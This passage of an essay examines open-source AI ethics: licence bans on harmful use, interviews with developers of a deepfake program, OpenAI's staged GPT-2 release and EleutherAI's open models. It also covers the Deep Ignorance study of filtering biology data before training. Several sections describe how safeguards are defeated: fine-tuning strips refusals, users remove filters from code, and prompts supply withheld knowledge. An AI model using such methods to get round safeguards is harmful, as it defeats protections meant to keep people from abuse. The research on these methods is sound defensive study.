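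The rule on use has not changed since. In November 2026 the Initiative reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, in *Open Source AI Salons* (Open Source Initiative, 2026), and its website still listed version 1.0 in December. But some companies have dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence and recommended the licence's "well-understood terms" to developers in *Gemma 4* (Google, 2026). The Apache licence does not ban harmful uses, so igorls's uncensored version of Gemma 4 12B broke no such ban.

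Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a RAIL licence to an open source one and back again. McDuff and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that developers think about misuse but are unsure whether RAIL clauses help.

### Who could sue?

A victim of misuse usually can't sue under a model's licence, because the agreement is between the developer and the user. To sue, the developer would need either copyright in the weights or a contract with the person who misused them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that most developers could rely on either. Courts may see weights as purely functional, and therefore outside copyright. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

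The Open Source AI Definition also allows for this possibility, noting that weights may be "free by their nature". If they are, copyleft terms for weights would have the same weakness as moral restrictions. For ordinary code, by contrast, Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan court that treated breaching a permissive licence's conditions as copyright infringement.

By late 2024 no model developer had gone to court to enforce use restrictions, although some platforms had suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers had obvious test cases, because people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court. Misuse is also hard to detect, because software that finds a restricted model inside a program may not be able to identify what the program's users do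 with it.

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The case relied on California's unfair competition law, so it didn't depend on who owned the weights or what their licence said. This is close to what Perens had recommended. Henderson and Lemley also think legislators, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

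### Can a ban work if nobody enforces it?

A licence might still discourage harm if people obey it voluntarily. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, David Gray Widder, who has interviewed developers of deepfake software, compares ethical licences to computer security measures, which can't stop every attack but can make attacks harder. He expects anonymous users to ignore a ban but companies to take it seriously, because their lawyers read licences. Fleming's reaction on behalf of the banks supports this, as does IBM's caution over the JSON licence. A ban might therefore deter a company from building a surveillance product on a model, but it would do little to stop an individual stalker.

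Licences may also influence what developers regard as normal. The Open Source Initiative describes them as agreements that express a community's "ethical assumptions", even when they don't spell these out. *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022), by a developer who supports it, argues that many things programmers now take for granted once seemed impossible. One example is Ehmke's own Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct for software projects, which hundreds of thousands of projects adopted despite its many detractors. A code of conduct is easier to uphold than a use restriction, though, because a project's leaders can see how the people it covers behave and can expel them.

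People also can't follow a rule they have never seen. Someone who builds on one of the 314 StarCoder applications may not know that the model came with restrictions. Developers kept copyleft licences in 39.0% of the steps from model to application, about nine times the rate for AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to decades of support from tools that warn programmers when copyleft code imposes obligations on their project. No such tool covers the whole path from model to application. One that did would alert application developers to the bans, but not a hobbyist who runs a model at home.

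## How did the makers of an open-source deepfake tool reason about harm?

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed people who built, supported and used an open-source deepfake program. A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. People make deepfakes for satire, art and film effects, but the researchers cite a 2019 analysis in which 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, and 99% of those depicted female celebrities. Anyone who worked on such software therefore had good reason to expect abuse.

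### The project and the interviews

To swap faces with this kind of program, a user usually collects many pictures of two people, trains a model on them, and has the model redraw one face with the other's expressions. Because the project supplies the code and users train the models themselves, any safeguard would be in the code, unlike a language model's refusals, which are stored in its weights.

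The project grew from code that an anonymous Reddit user had posted in a deepfake forum, which Reddit later banned. Its first leader copied the code to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License, a copyleft licence. No company ran the project, though it accepted donations. More than 500 users were often online at once in its chat server and message board, where they asked for technical help and showed each other their videos.

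Widder and colleagues chose the project, which they don't name, as an extreme case in which ethical reasoning might be especially easy to see, and because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. The leaders had posted a statement on the project's GitHub page that listed benefits such as art, political commentary and learning about AI, and refused support for unethical or illegal uses. They were probably more concerned about abuse than most people who write such software.

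Widder interviewed eleven people, all men and mostly from the United States and Europe. They included developers, testers, moderators, hobbyist users and people who made deepfakes professionally. They had a median of seven years' experience in programming and two in AI. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and two took place by text chat. Widder also observed discussions in the project's chat room and on GitHub. The project's leaders helped write the recruitment message and one of them posted it, so people who used the software for abuse had little reason to come forward.

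### "Very limited control"

Many participants thought the project's open source status left them powerless. One leader said, "We've got very limited control," and explained that free software has no restrictions on use. A contributor said nobody could undo the choice of the GPL: "There is no takesies-backsies." A moderator thought giving up open source would "kill the project" and that the project would lose free help and ideas.

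The leaders had discussed a filter that would detect and block pornographic images, and a watermark, visible or hidden, that would identify the finished video as fake. Many participants saw "no point" in such safeguards, because anyone could find the relevant code and "just rip it out again". Some also objected on moral grounds, saying that to force restrictions on people they would have to "actively invade our user systems". This is close to Stallman's view that users should control their own computing.

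One leader predicted that filters would backfire because somebody would fork the project and users would move to a version with no ethical guidelines or moderators. Another participant expected a similar result if GitHub deleted the code, because after GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, copies of it spread widely. A third pointed out that some deepfake apps have filters for nude pictures, but those apps process users' photos on a central server, which gives their makers a control that the project lacked.

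The GPL restricted the leaders less than they suggested. Widder and colleagues note that the leader who lamented his lack of control had helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have been hard because many anonymous past contributors would have had to consent. But the GPL had always allowed the leaders to add a filter, as long as users were free to remove it.

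A filter can prevent some abuse even if users can remove it. One participant said that people who want to make abusive pornography aren't very interested in how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought restrictions "would stop a lot of people already", though they wouldn't stop very good programmers. Widder agreed in *Episode 4*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, and called such a restriction a "speed bump". He argued that stopping even 10% of harmful uses would make a real difference to the women who would otherwise be victims.

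The worry about forks is harder to answer, because one skilled person could remove the filter and publish the altered version, so unskilled users would only have to find it. But somebody would also have to maintain that version and help its users. Nobody on the project had tried a filter, and Widder and colleagues recommend that researchers study how long such restrictions last.

### "This genie's out of the bottle"

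Participants also argued that deepfakes would spread and improve whatever they did. One spoke of "the steam engine that is progress". They pointed to rival programs that would remain if theirs disappeared. Another participant, a leader, discussed the likelihood that somebody had used the project to try to influence an election, and said they would otherwise have used another app. He said of his own work that this sort of thing would come about "whether or not I participated".

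The same belief made some of them sceptical of laws against deepfakes. One said a ban would only drive the activity underground. But a law can reduce abuse without reaching every offender, for instance if it is used against public websites, as in San Francisco's lawsuit.

The participants were right that nobody could take back the existing code, but the technology might have improved more slowly without them. Widder said in the Open Source Initiative interview that many open source projects are short of labour, so volunteers can slow a technology down by working elsewhere. The moderator's fear of losing free help suggests that labour mattered to this project too.

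A volunteer might still be right that leaving would change very little. Some participants described other projects as competitors in a race, which would continue if one person dropped out. Widder and colleagues compare this to the debate on nuclear proliferation, because many uncoordinated developers would all have to stop. Each developer can truthfully say that someone else would do the work, as the locksmith in Ehmke's parable assumed, even though their combined work makes abuse easier. The effect of holding back a release depends on how good the alternatives are.

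### "You can't blame the paint manufacturer"

Some participants saw the program as a neutral tool and thought only the user was to blame for misusing it. One compared it to paint: "If I painted something offensive, you can't blame the paint manufacturer." Others compared it to Photoshop. One of them admitted that face-swapping software was more powerful than Photoshop and could do more harm, but thought its use "has to be left to the individual conscience of the user".

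Stallman's comparison of software to a pen makes much the same point. Both comparisons work best for tools with a huge range of ordinary uses. A participant warned against holding back "a wonderful technology" because of "a couple of bad actors", but the 2019 analysis found that nearly all deepfakes online were abusive. The analysis covered deepfakes in general, not just this project's, and would have missed harmless videos people kept private, but the proportion of misuse it found is still far higher than for paint.

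Widder objects that design makes some uses easier than others. He told the Open Source Initiative that a person can throw a gun like a frisbee, but it makes a bad frisbee. A face-swapping program likewise makes it easy to put someone into a video without their cooperation, and its developers decide how much work this takes.

Even if the user deserves all the blame for an abusive video, the developer still has a reason to prevent it if they can do so with little effort. The paint comparison doesn't apply here, because a manufacturer can't make paint that is unusable for depicting real people.

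### Wide access and public doubt

Several participants saw wide access as good in itself. One leader said he wanted to open an "impenetrable area of computer science" to as many people as possible. Another participant was thrilled that the "everyman" might match the work of industry professionals. Widder and colleagues connect this view to the free software movement's aim of taking technology out of the hands of a few. They also remark on the word "everyman", since the people who made and used these tools were largely men, while the victims were overwhelmingly women.

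Some participants went further and argued that more deepfakes would protect the public. A leader called this inoculation, "teaching people not to just blindly believe what they see". Another participant argued that if only a few wealthy experts had Photoshop, people would be less likely to question a doctored photograph because they would have seen so few.

This is a reasonable argument about political hoaxes, but it applies poorly to faked pornography, which can humiliate victims even when every viewer knows the video is fake. General distrust is also harmful. One participant found it scary that people might never be able to trust video evidence again. Day (2023), summarizing a reading group's discussion, gives the example of domestic violence, where victims already struggle to get evidence and fakes could cast doubt on what they have.

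Other participants took reassurance from how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake. They thought few people with bad intentions would put in the effort or buy the hardware. A minor contributor speculated that the developers kept the program difficult on purpose, to weed out people who knew little about technology. But the leaders were trying to make the results more realistic, and at least one wanted the technology to be as accessible as possible. This reassurance also conflicts with the claim that safeguards are pointless, because if difficulty deters abusers, a filter that takes skill to remove should deter some of them too.

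Since then, making fake images has become much easier. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for producing images of particular people, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. In the more than 2,000 models it analysed in detail, 96% of the targets were women, and some targets were Instagram users without large followings. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people with no technical skills make sexual images within minutes. The participants had mentioned only a handful of rivals. These newer tools mostly produce still images, so convincing video may take more work. But the participants assumed that the difficulty of making fake sexual images would protect people, and it no longer does.

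### Refusing to help

The project's leaders acted against abuse in ways they considered compatible with the licence. In a public statement, they said the program was not for changing faces without consent. Under the chat server's "Safe For Work" rule, anyone who even discussed sexual content faced an immediate ban. Leaders recalled banning people who asked for help with sexual videos, often after discussing the case among themselves.

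The developers' main sanction was refusing to give technical help. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader said. Freedom 0 entitles people to run a program but not to take up its author's time. Another participant saw refusal as a choice about his own labour, since he had no duty to teach anyone to put a film star's face into pornography.

The ban covered all pornography because the leaders couldn't check consent. One leader didn't object to pornography itself, but he realised that the person in a video could be a user's willing wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and he wasn't going to spend time investigating. A blanket ban was easier for volunteers to apply than a rule about consent would have been.

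Help seems to matter to people who make abusive images. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined 25 threads of guides and tutorials on a forum for sexual deepfakes. Creators mainly struggled to find pictures of the target's face, learn the software and get powerful hardware. Somebody who can't get help with the software may give up.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 282,154 comments in a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people. Among the users who posted under a name, 71 began by discussing or requesting images and later posted their own. Of these, 40 (56.3%) had previously dealt with "educators", people who shared guides and answered technical questions. One user asked for a guide to training a model, received a link, and later posted a first image.

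This doesn't prove that the help caused the change. The keenest people may just ask more questions, and Medeiros and colleagues don't report how many users got help but never made an image. Over 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only a small minority of users. The study also shows that refusing help is a weak sanction, because someone banned from one project can ask on another forum. Even there, only 3.7% of requests for images or resources received a reply containing either.

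A ban on asking for help also doesn't stop people who already know how to use the program or who don't reveal their purpose. One leader said of such users, "they're not going to tell us".

### The crash logs

One leader said he had learned of pornographic uses from crash logs, which record what a program was doing when it failed. He tried not to read those details. He acknowledged that "you could argue that I should ban people" as soon as he saw such uses, but the reports helped him fix faults, and he said, "I want to make the software better."

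This is the study's clearest case of a developer who had evidence of a use he opposed and a way to punish it. The licence didn't prevent him from banning people from the project's forums, and the existence of rival programs wasn't his reason for holding back. He repeated that he couldn't stop people from using the software, but he said he tolerated the reports because he found them useful. Fixing the faults they described also made the program work better for the people whose uses he disliked.

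The leader may have faced practical obstacles. A crash log might not identify a forum member or show whether the person in the video had consented, and reading logs to police users would raise privacy concerns. A banned user would also keep the software. But the leader didn't give these as his reasons. Ehmke has asked whether the justifications in the study are "comforting fictions" that separate developers from the effects of their work. That seems too harsh a description of the arguments about forks and rival programs, because both do limit what a developer can do. It better fits the leader's response to the crash logs, because he could have done a little more and decided that improving the program mattered more to him.

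### Conscience and outside pressure

Participants gave various moral reasons for opposing abuse. Many cared about consent. One asked himself, "would I show my mom?" A man who ran a deepfake marketing business followed standards he had learned as a photojournalist. But some thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

The leaders also had a practical reason to take a public position. After the media associated the project with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its page behind a login, and Discord banned some members. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to being delisted and blocked. He deleted pornographic images from old discussions on GitHub and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition for removing the login barrier. A user thought that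 without the public statement, GitHub might have shut the project down.

Another leader remembered the statement differently, as something they all happened to agree on. Both accounts could be true, since pressure may have led people to write down what they already believed. But the pressure clearly affected how much work they did. The interviews also showed concern for reputation. One leader said he wouldn't "feel particularly bad" if someone used the program for something he disagreed with, because he wasn't naïve, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

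Incentives can therefore encourage restraint as well as release, but they did so unevenly. The project's leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and had apparently faced no similar penalties. Developers who expect such inconsistency have less reason to clean up a project. Widder and colleagues recommend that platforms publish clear rules on downstream use and apply them to everyone.

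### Faulty code and harmful use

Widder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from software. Implementation harm comes from faults that developers can fix without changing the software's purpose, such as a privacy leak or biased training data. Use harm occurs when the software works as its developers intended but somebody uses it to hurt others.

Open code makes implementation harm easier to find because anyone can inspect it, see who wrote each line and propose a correction. One participant recalled a closed face-swapping app whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it, which used other people's computers to earn money. Someone would have been more likely to notice the miner if the code had been published. Day cautions that this depends on enough people looking at the code, which is less likely in a small project.

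Reading the code of a face-swapping program does not reveal who has used it to make a video of a colleague. This abuse does not come from a fault that developers could correct, and a program that swaps faces more accurately also makes the abuse more convincing. Open source helps people find flaws in the code that could cause harm, but it also helps harmful use spread, because the freedoms that let people inspect and improve the code also let them use and share it for anything.

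The researchers treat the distinction as a continuum because design affects use. A nudity filter, for example, might prevent some harm, but a developer who thinks only about bugs would never consider adding one, because its absence isn't a fault in the ordinary sense.

Much advice on ethical AI assumes that developers know who will use their software and can choose their customers. Widder and colleagues give the example of Google, which knew its customer and what the software was for. After its employees objected, Google decided not to renew a contract to supply the US military with AI that could improve drone targeting. The deepfake developers had no contract to cancel and didn't know most of their users. They could still influence the program's design and choose what help to give and what to build next.

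### Other deepfake developers

The study covers eleven people from one project, so it can help explain how their arguments fit together but can't show how common these views are among volunteers. Widder and colleagues warn that open source communities differ widely and that what people say in interviews may not match what they do. The study also predates the spread of today's open-weight models.

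Some of the same reasoning appears in a Packt handbook by developers of Faceswap, an open-source face-swapping program. In *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, they say they are "very troubled" by unethical uses of Faceswap but support tools that people can use ethically. The handbook also describes the technology as "out of the bag". Widder and colleagues kept the project they studied anonymous, so its developers may or may not be the same people.

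Professional developers may be in a different position, because a company can turn down customers. *Decent deepfakes* (2024), from the University of Tübingen, describes Maria Pawelec's interviews with some of them about their beliefs and the role of ethics in their daily work. Professionals in Widder's study wanted to distance themselves from abuse, and some preferred the term "synthetic media" to "deepfakes". But professional work was not always far from abuse. Vice reported that the creator of a celebrated series of Tom Cruise deepfakes linked to DeepFaceLab, the open-source program he had used, and that non-consensual pornography was only two clicks away from his video.

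DeepFaceLab's developer, iperov, reacted to outside pressure very differently from the leaders Widder interviewed. In 2024 GitHub proposed banning tools designed for making non-consensual sexual images, and asked him to remove links to mrdeepfakes.com, a site that hosted such images. In the public discussion of GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, he objected that the links led only to the site's forum. He warned that such rules would make developers "go underground" and leave researchers with nothing to train deepfake detectors on. The site closed for good in 2025 after losing a service provider, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

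GitHub's staff replied that they wanted iperov's research to stay public and were asking only for a few changes. He said he had spent several years on a new face-replacement tool and had planned to release it openly, but would now give it only to "VIP customers". He was willing to restrict access, but as a protest against GitHub's policy rather than to prevent abuse.

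## Why did volunteers openly release the kind of language model that OpenAI kept closed?

EleutherAI is a group of volunteers who set out in 2020 to reproduce one of OpenAI's closed language models, continuing a dispute that had begun a year earlier over another OpenAI model, GPT-2. The group published its reasons while it was still training larger models, whereas the deepfake developers explained theirs to an interviewer after their code had spread.

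### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could continue a prompt fairly coherently for a page or more. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and mass-produced spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could copy its results, but hoped that few would at first and that people would have time to discuss the consequences. It called withholding the full model an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong.

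AI researchers usually published their trained models at the time, and many objected when OpenAI withheld its own. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it. Much like the deepfake developer who spoke of inoculation, he thought public awareness was the best protection against deceptive technologies. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few realised that photographs could be altered, but Photoshop has since made people suspicious.

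Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that text is different, because people mostly use pictures to back up what they say in words. He was especially worried about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Companies and governments already did this, but they had to pay people to write comments or reuse a template that gave them away. A language model could cheaply write endless varied comments. This is a good answer to Zhang, because readers who know that fake comments exist still can't tell which comments are fake.

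Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous models if OpenAI committed to a release date, and Zelikman expected somebody to publish a copy within months anyway. Zelikman valued OpenAI's decision partly because it gave researchers and lawmakers a chance to work out how to handle such cases before the stakes were higher.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing power, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Keeping the model closed would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But a government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard said that both outcomes sounded bad and that he didn't know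 whether OpenAI should release the model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI had borrowed "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers keep a flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that no company could fix the public's vulnerability to fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics, at least.

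OpenAI then moved closer to its critics' position. It published larger versions in May and August, shared the full model with outside researchers, and released it to everyone in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. For most of the nine-month delay, the public could download only the smaller versions, so the lack of strong evidence doesn't prove that the delay was needless.

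### A student's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. Google had given him most of the computing power free through a research programme. He planned to publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published a smaller version, which was slightly larger than any that OpenAI had released by then.

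Leahy thought that people would learn to deal with online misinformation sooner if they could see what the technology did. He invited critics to change his mind, read all their replies and spent an hour talking to OpenAI's staff, who told him more about the dangers but didn't persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. If they ridiculed or overtook anyone who delayed a release, few would dare to delay when it mattered. Leahy decided against release, though he still believed most of what he had said in favour of it.

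By this time he also knew that his copy was poor. His *Addendum* compares it with GPT-2 by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. He doubted that it could write even as well as OpenAI's smallest version. But he thought somebody might use it as a starting point for a better model and save computing power, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

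Leahy had complete control over his copy and chose to withhold it, so he can't have thought that volunteers were powerless to prevent misuse. He expected a release to do little direct harm, but he also cared about the example it would set. He gave up very little, though, since the model was nearly useless, and he called the decision mostly symbolic. People at a famous laboratory had also listened to him respectfully, which some commenters thought had made him more receptive.

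Two master's students made the opposite choice later that summer and released their own copy. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many other people could do the same, because they themselves had no previous experience in language modelling. They also thought language models were the best available defence against machine-written text.

### A chat server tries to copy GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. It let selected people use the model through its own service but didn't release the weights. That July Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 openly. The group soon named itself EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy still had free access to Google's computers. In its account of the first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the founders didn't expect to get far but had nothing better to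 do at the height of the pandemic.

EleutherAI's early members wanted the public to be able to use and examine a model like GPT-3, so that companies couldn't hide its dangers. Anyone could join the group, and Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Members also had more ordinary reasons. One was annoyed that OpenAI hadn't given him access to GPT-3, and another joined because he was bored, then spent a month collecting and processing data. Some became concerned about safety later, through discussions on the group's server.

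The group's first major release was the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, which it described in a paper on New Year's Day 2021. It then published a series of models.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | OpenAI | 117 million | February 2019 |
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | November 2019 |
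| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | None; use through OpenAI's service |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | March 2021 |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | June 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Early 2022 |

EleutherAI's members left the GPT-Neo models on their hard drives for months before publishing them, because the group saw them as practice for something bigger. GPT-J performed about as well as a similarly sized version of GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model, though it was only about a ninth the size of the full GPT-3. EleutherAI took a year to produce it, partly because of a chip shortage.

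In January 2021, the cloud computing company CoreWeave offered EleutherAI chips to train a GPT-3-sized model. In return, EleutherAI agreed to thank the company publicly, make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. EleutherAI had intended to publish the weights anyway, but promising to do so before training began made it harder to withhold them if the finished model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

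### Three arguments for release

In a 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI said its members had extensively discussed the trade-off between risks and benefits and had concluded that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm.

The members argued that some important safety research was possible only with large models. Working out how a model produces its answers requires access to its weights, and some abilities appear only in larger models. They thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a larger version of existing language models, so researchers should study those models while they were still fairly harmless. They were confident that models of GPT-3's size wouldn't cause a catastrophe, because GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused one.

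The volunteers also said they would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and they had no prospect of training one, so the limit didn't restrict their work. But it shows that they didn't think everyone should have access to every model, whatever the consequences. Size was also a crude way to define the limit, since newer models can do far more than GPT-3 without being thousands of times larger.

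The members next argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had occurred when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that a fairly simple method worked if the developer spent enough money, and the members' post listed six comparable projects from other organisations. They argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. They also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it was futile to try to keep the technology from those people. They offered no data for either 99% figure.

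Finally, they argued that secrecy would give no lasting protection. They saw language models as only the latest tool for spreading falsehoods, alongside troll farms and social media algorithms, and thought society needed to study the attacks and develop defences. A company that put its model behind a paid service could, in their view, claim credit for safety while giving up little. Like Zhang, they compared the technology to Photoshop.

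The post didn't discuss the argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019, which was that holding back even a fairly harmless model would support a norm. EleutherAI published its models partly because it considered them fairly harmless. The difference might be due to a change at OpenAI, which was releasing GPT-2 in stages when Leahy made his decision but was keeping the weights of GPT-3, a commercial product.

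### Which arguments depended on weak models?

Of the members' reasons for releasing a model, the reassurance they took from GPT-3's record has weakened most. A year without disaster was evidence about GPT-3 and similar models, but not much about more capable ones. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, has since written working attacks on Firefox in a test.

The claim that the worst actors already had access is also more plausible for some harms than for others. It was plausible for propaganda, which governments can pay for, and Howard had made a similar point. But a person who wants sexual images of an acquaintance may have little money or skill, so a free model makes a big difference to what they can do. The same would be true of a model that gave an amateur an expert's help with hacking or dangerous viruses.

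EleutherAI exaggerated how easily anyone could copy GPT-3. When it published the post, its largest model was at most GPT-J, which was about a thirtieth of the size. But costs did fall quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20, compared with Howard's estimate of $50,000 or more. EleutherAI's members were therefore right that secrecy wouldn't last. It could still delay others, and the members themselves cited an OpenAI estimate that catching up would take about six months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. Willison also quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later compared predicting AI risks to trading, where people may be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

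The case for research access has held up better, because researchers still need weights to study how a model works internally. But companies now publish many capable models, so another release adds less than GPT-Neo did. Models with published training data are scarcer, and EleutherAI has moved towards supplying them. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of models with saved copies from different points in training and a record of the order of their training data.

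### What researchers did with the models

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models to study how language models behave. In her statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she explains that because the training data is public, anyone can check whether a model invented a passage or had seen it before. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. EleutherAI counts more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 research papers.

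The promised research therefore took place, but these totals don't measure how much it improved safety, and many of the downloads presumably had nothing to do with safety. EleutherAI also says that its community members helped to start or contributed to other projects, including Stable Diffusion, which people later used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The 2021 post, which covered only language models, didn't consider this kind of harm.

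Biderman put more emphasis than the post did on who should make decisions about a model. She argued that developers can't foresee every context in which people will use it, so the best way for them to support ethical use is to give users full information. She also said that the safety filters on commercial models did more to make the models look safe than to make them safe. Weak filters are a good reason to distrust companies' claims, but they don't show that open weights are safer, because a company that runs a closed model can still fix it or ban a user.

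### How Leahy and EleutherAI changed

EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023. The Decoder quotes the group as explaining that most contributors couldn't sustain cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, so its recent work is only partly evidence about volunteers.

The founders had left by then to work full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, the new leaders said they would pursue only projects that they didn't expect to increase the overall risk of an existential catastrophe. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that the group could weigh its major releases carefully but couldn't examine everything people said in the public channels of its chat server.

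In 2022, Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a safety research company whose default was the opposite of EleutherAI's. Conjecture described its publication model as "non-disclosure-by-default", with an internal review before it shared anything. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* says that organisations training large models must be extremely careful about speeding up progress in AI.

This was less of a reversal than it might seem. Conjecture still defended EleutherAI's releases, arguing that the main danger came from knowing that large language models were possible. It also argued that published weights would help safety researchers more than they would speed up AI development, and said that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. Leahy agreed to serve on the board of the new non-profit.

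Connor Leahy has since become better known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. According to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that aims to prevent this. His career fits a judgement of the consequences that changed as models improved better than it fits a fixed belief that everyone should have access. However, he also moved from a volunteer community that celebrated releases to organisations that valued caution, which may help explain the change.

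### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

EleutherAI later looked for a safeguard that would still work after a model was published. Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals, but it can't simply uncover knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of EleutherAI and AISI, tested whether developers could protect a model by removing text relevant to biological weapons before training.

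They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious biological vocabulary. In the main stage of training, the program kept the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, which were about 92% of the total.

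The strictest filter removed all the rest. A milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a second program, which checked whether they were about dangerous biology. This reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from about 9% to 5%. Checking documents in two steps took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions, as a stand-in for related dangerous knowledge. They didn't test whether the models could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and scored no better than chance when they weren't given a list of possible answers. On general knowledge and reasoning, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

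O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, adjusting the weights up to 10,000 times. The filtered models still knew substantially less than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred adjustments. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly broke a different safeguard that the researchers had added after training.

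The protection has limits. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone who can do that much fine-tuning can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training text would be a bigger obstacle, because it might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A filtered model can also use dangerous information pasted into a prompt. Adding the rival safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and pasted information.

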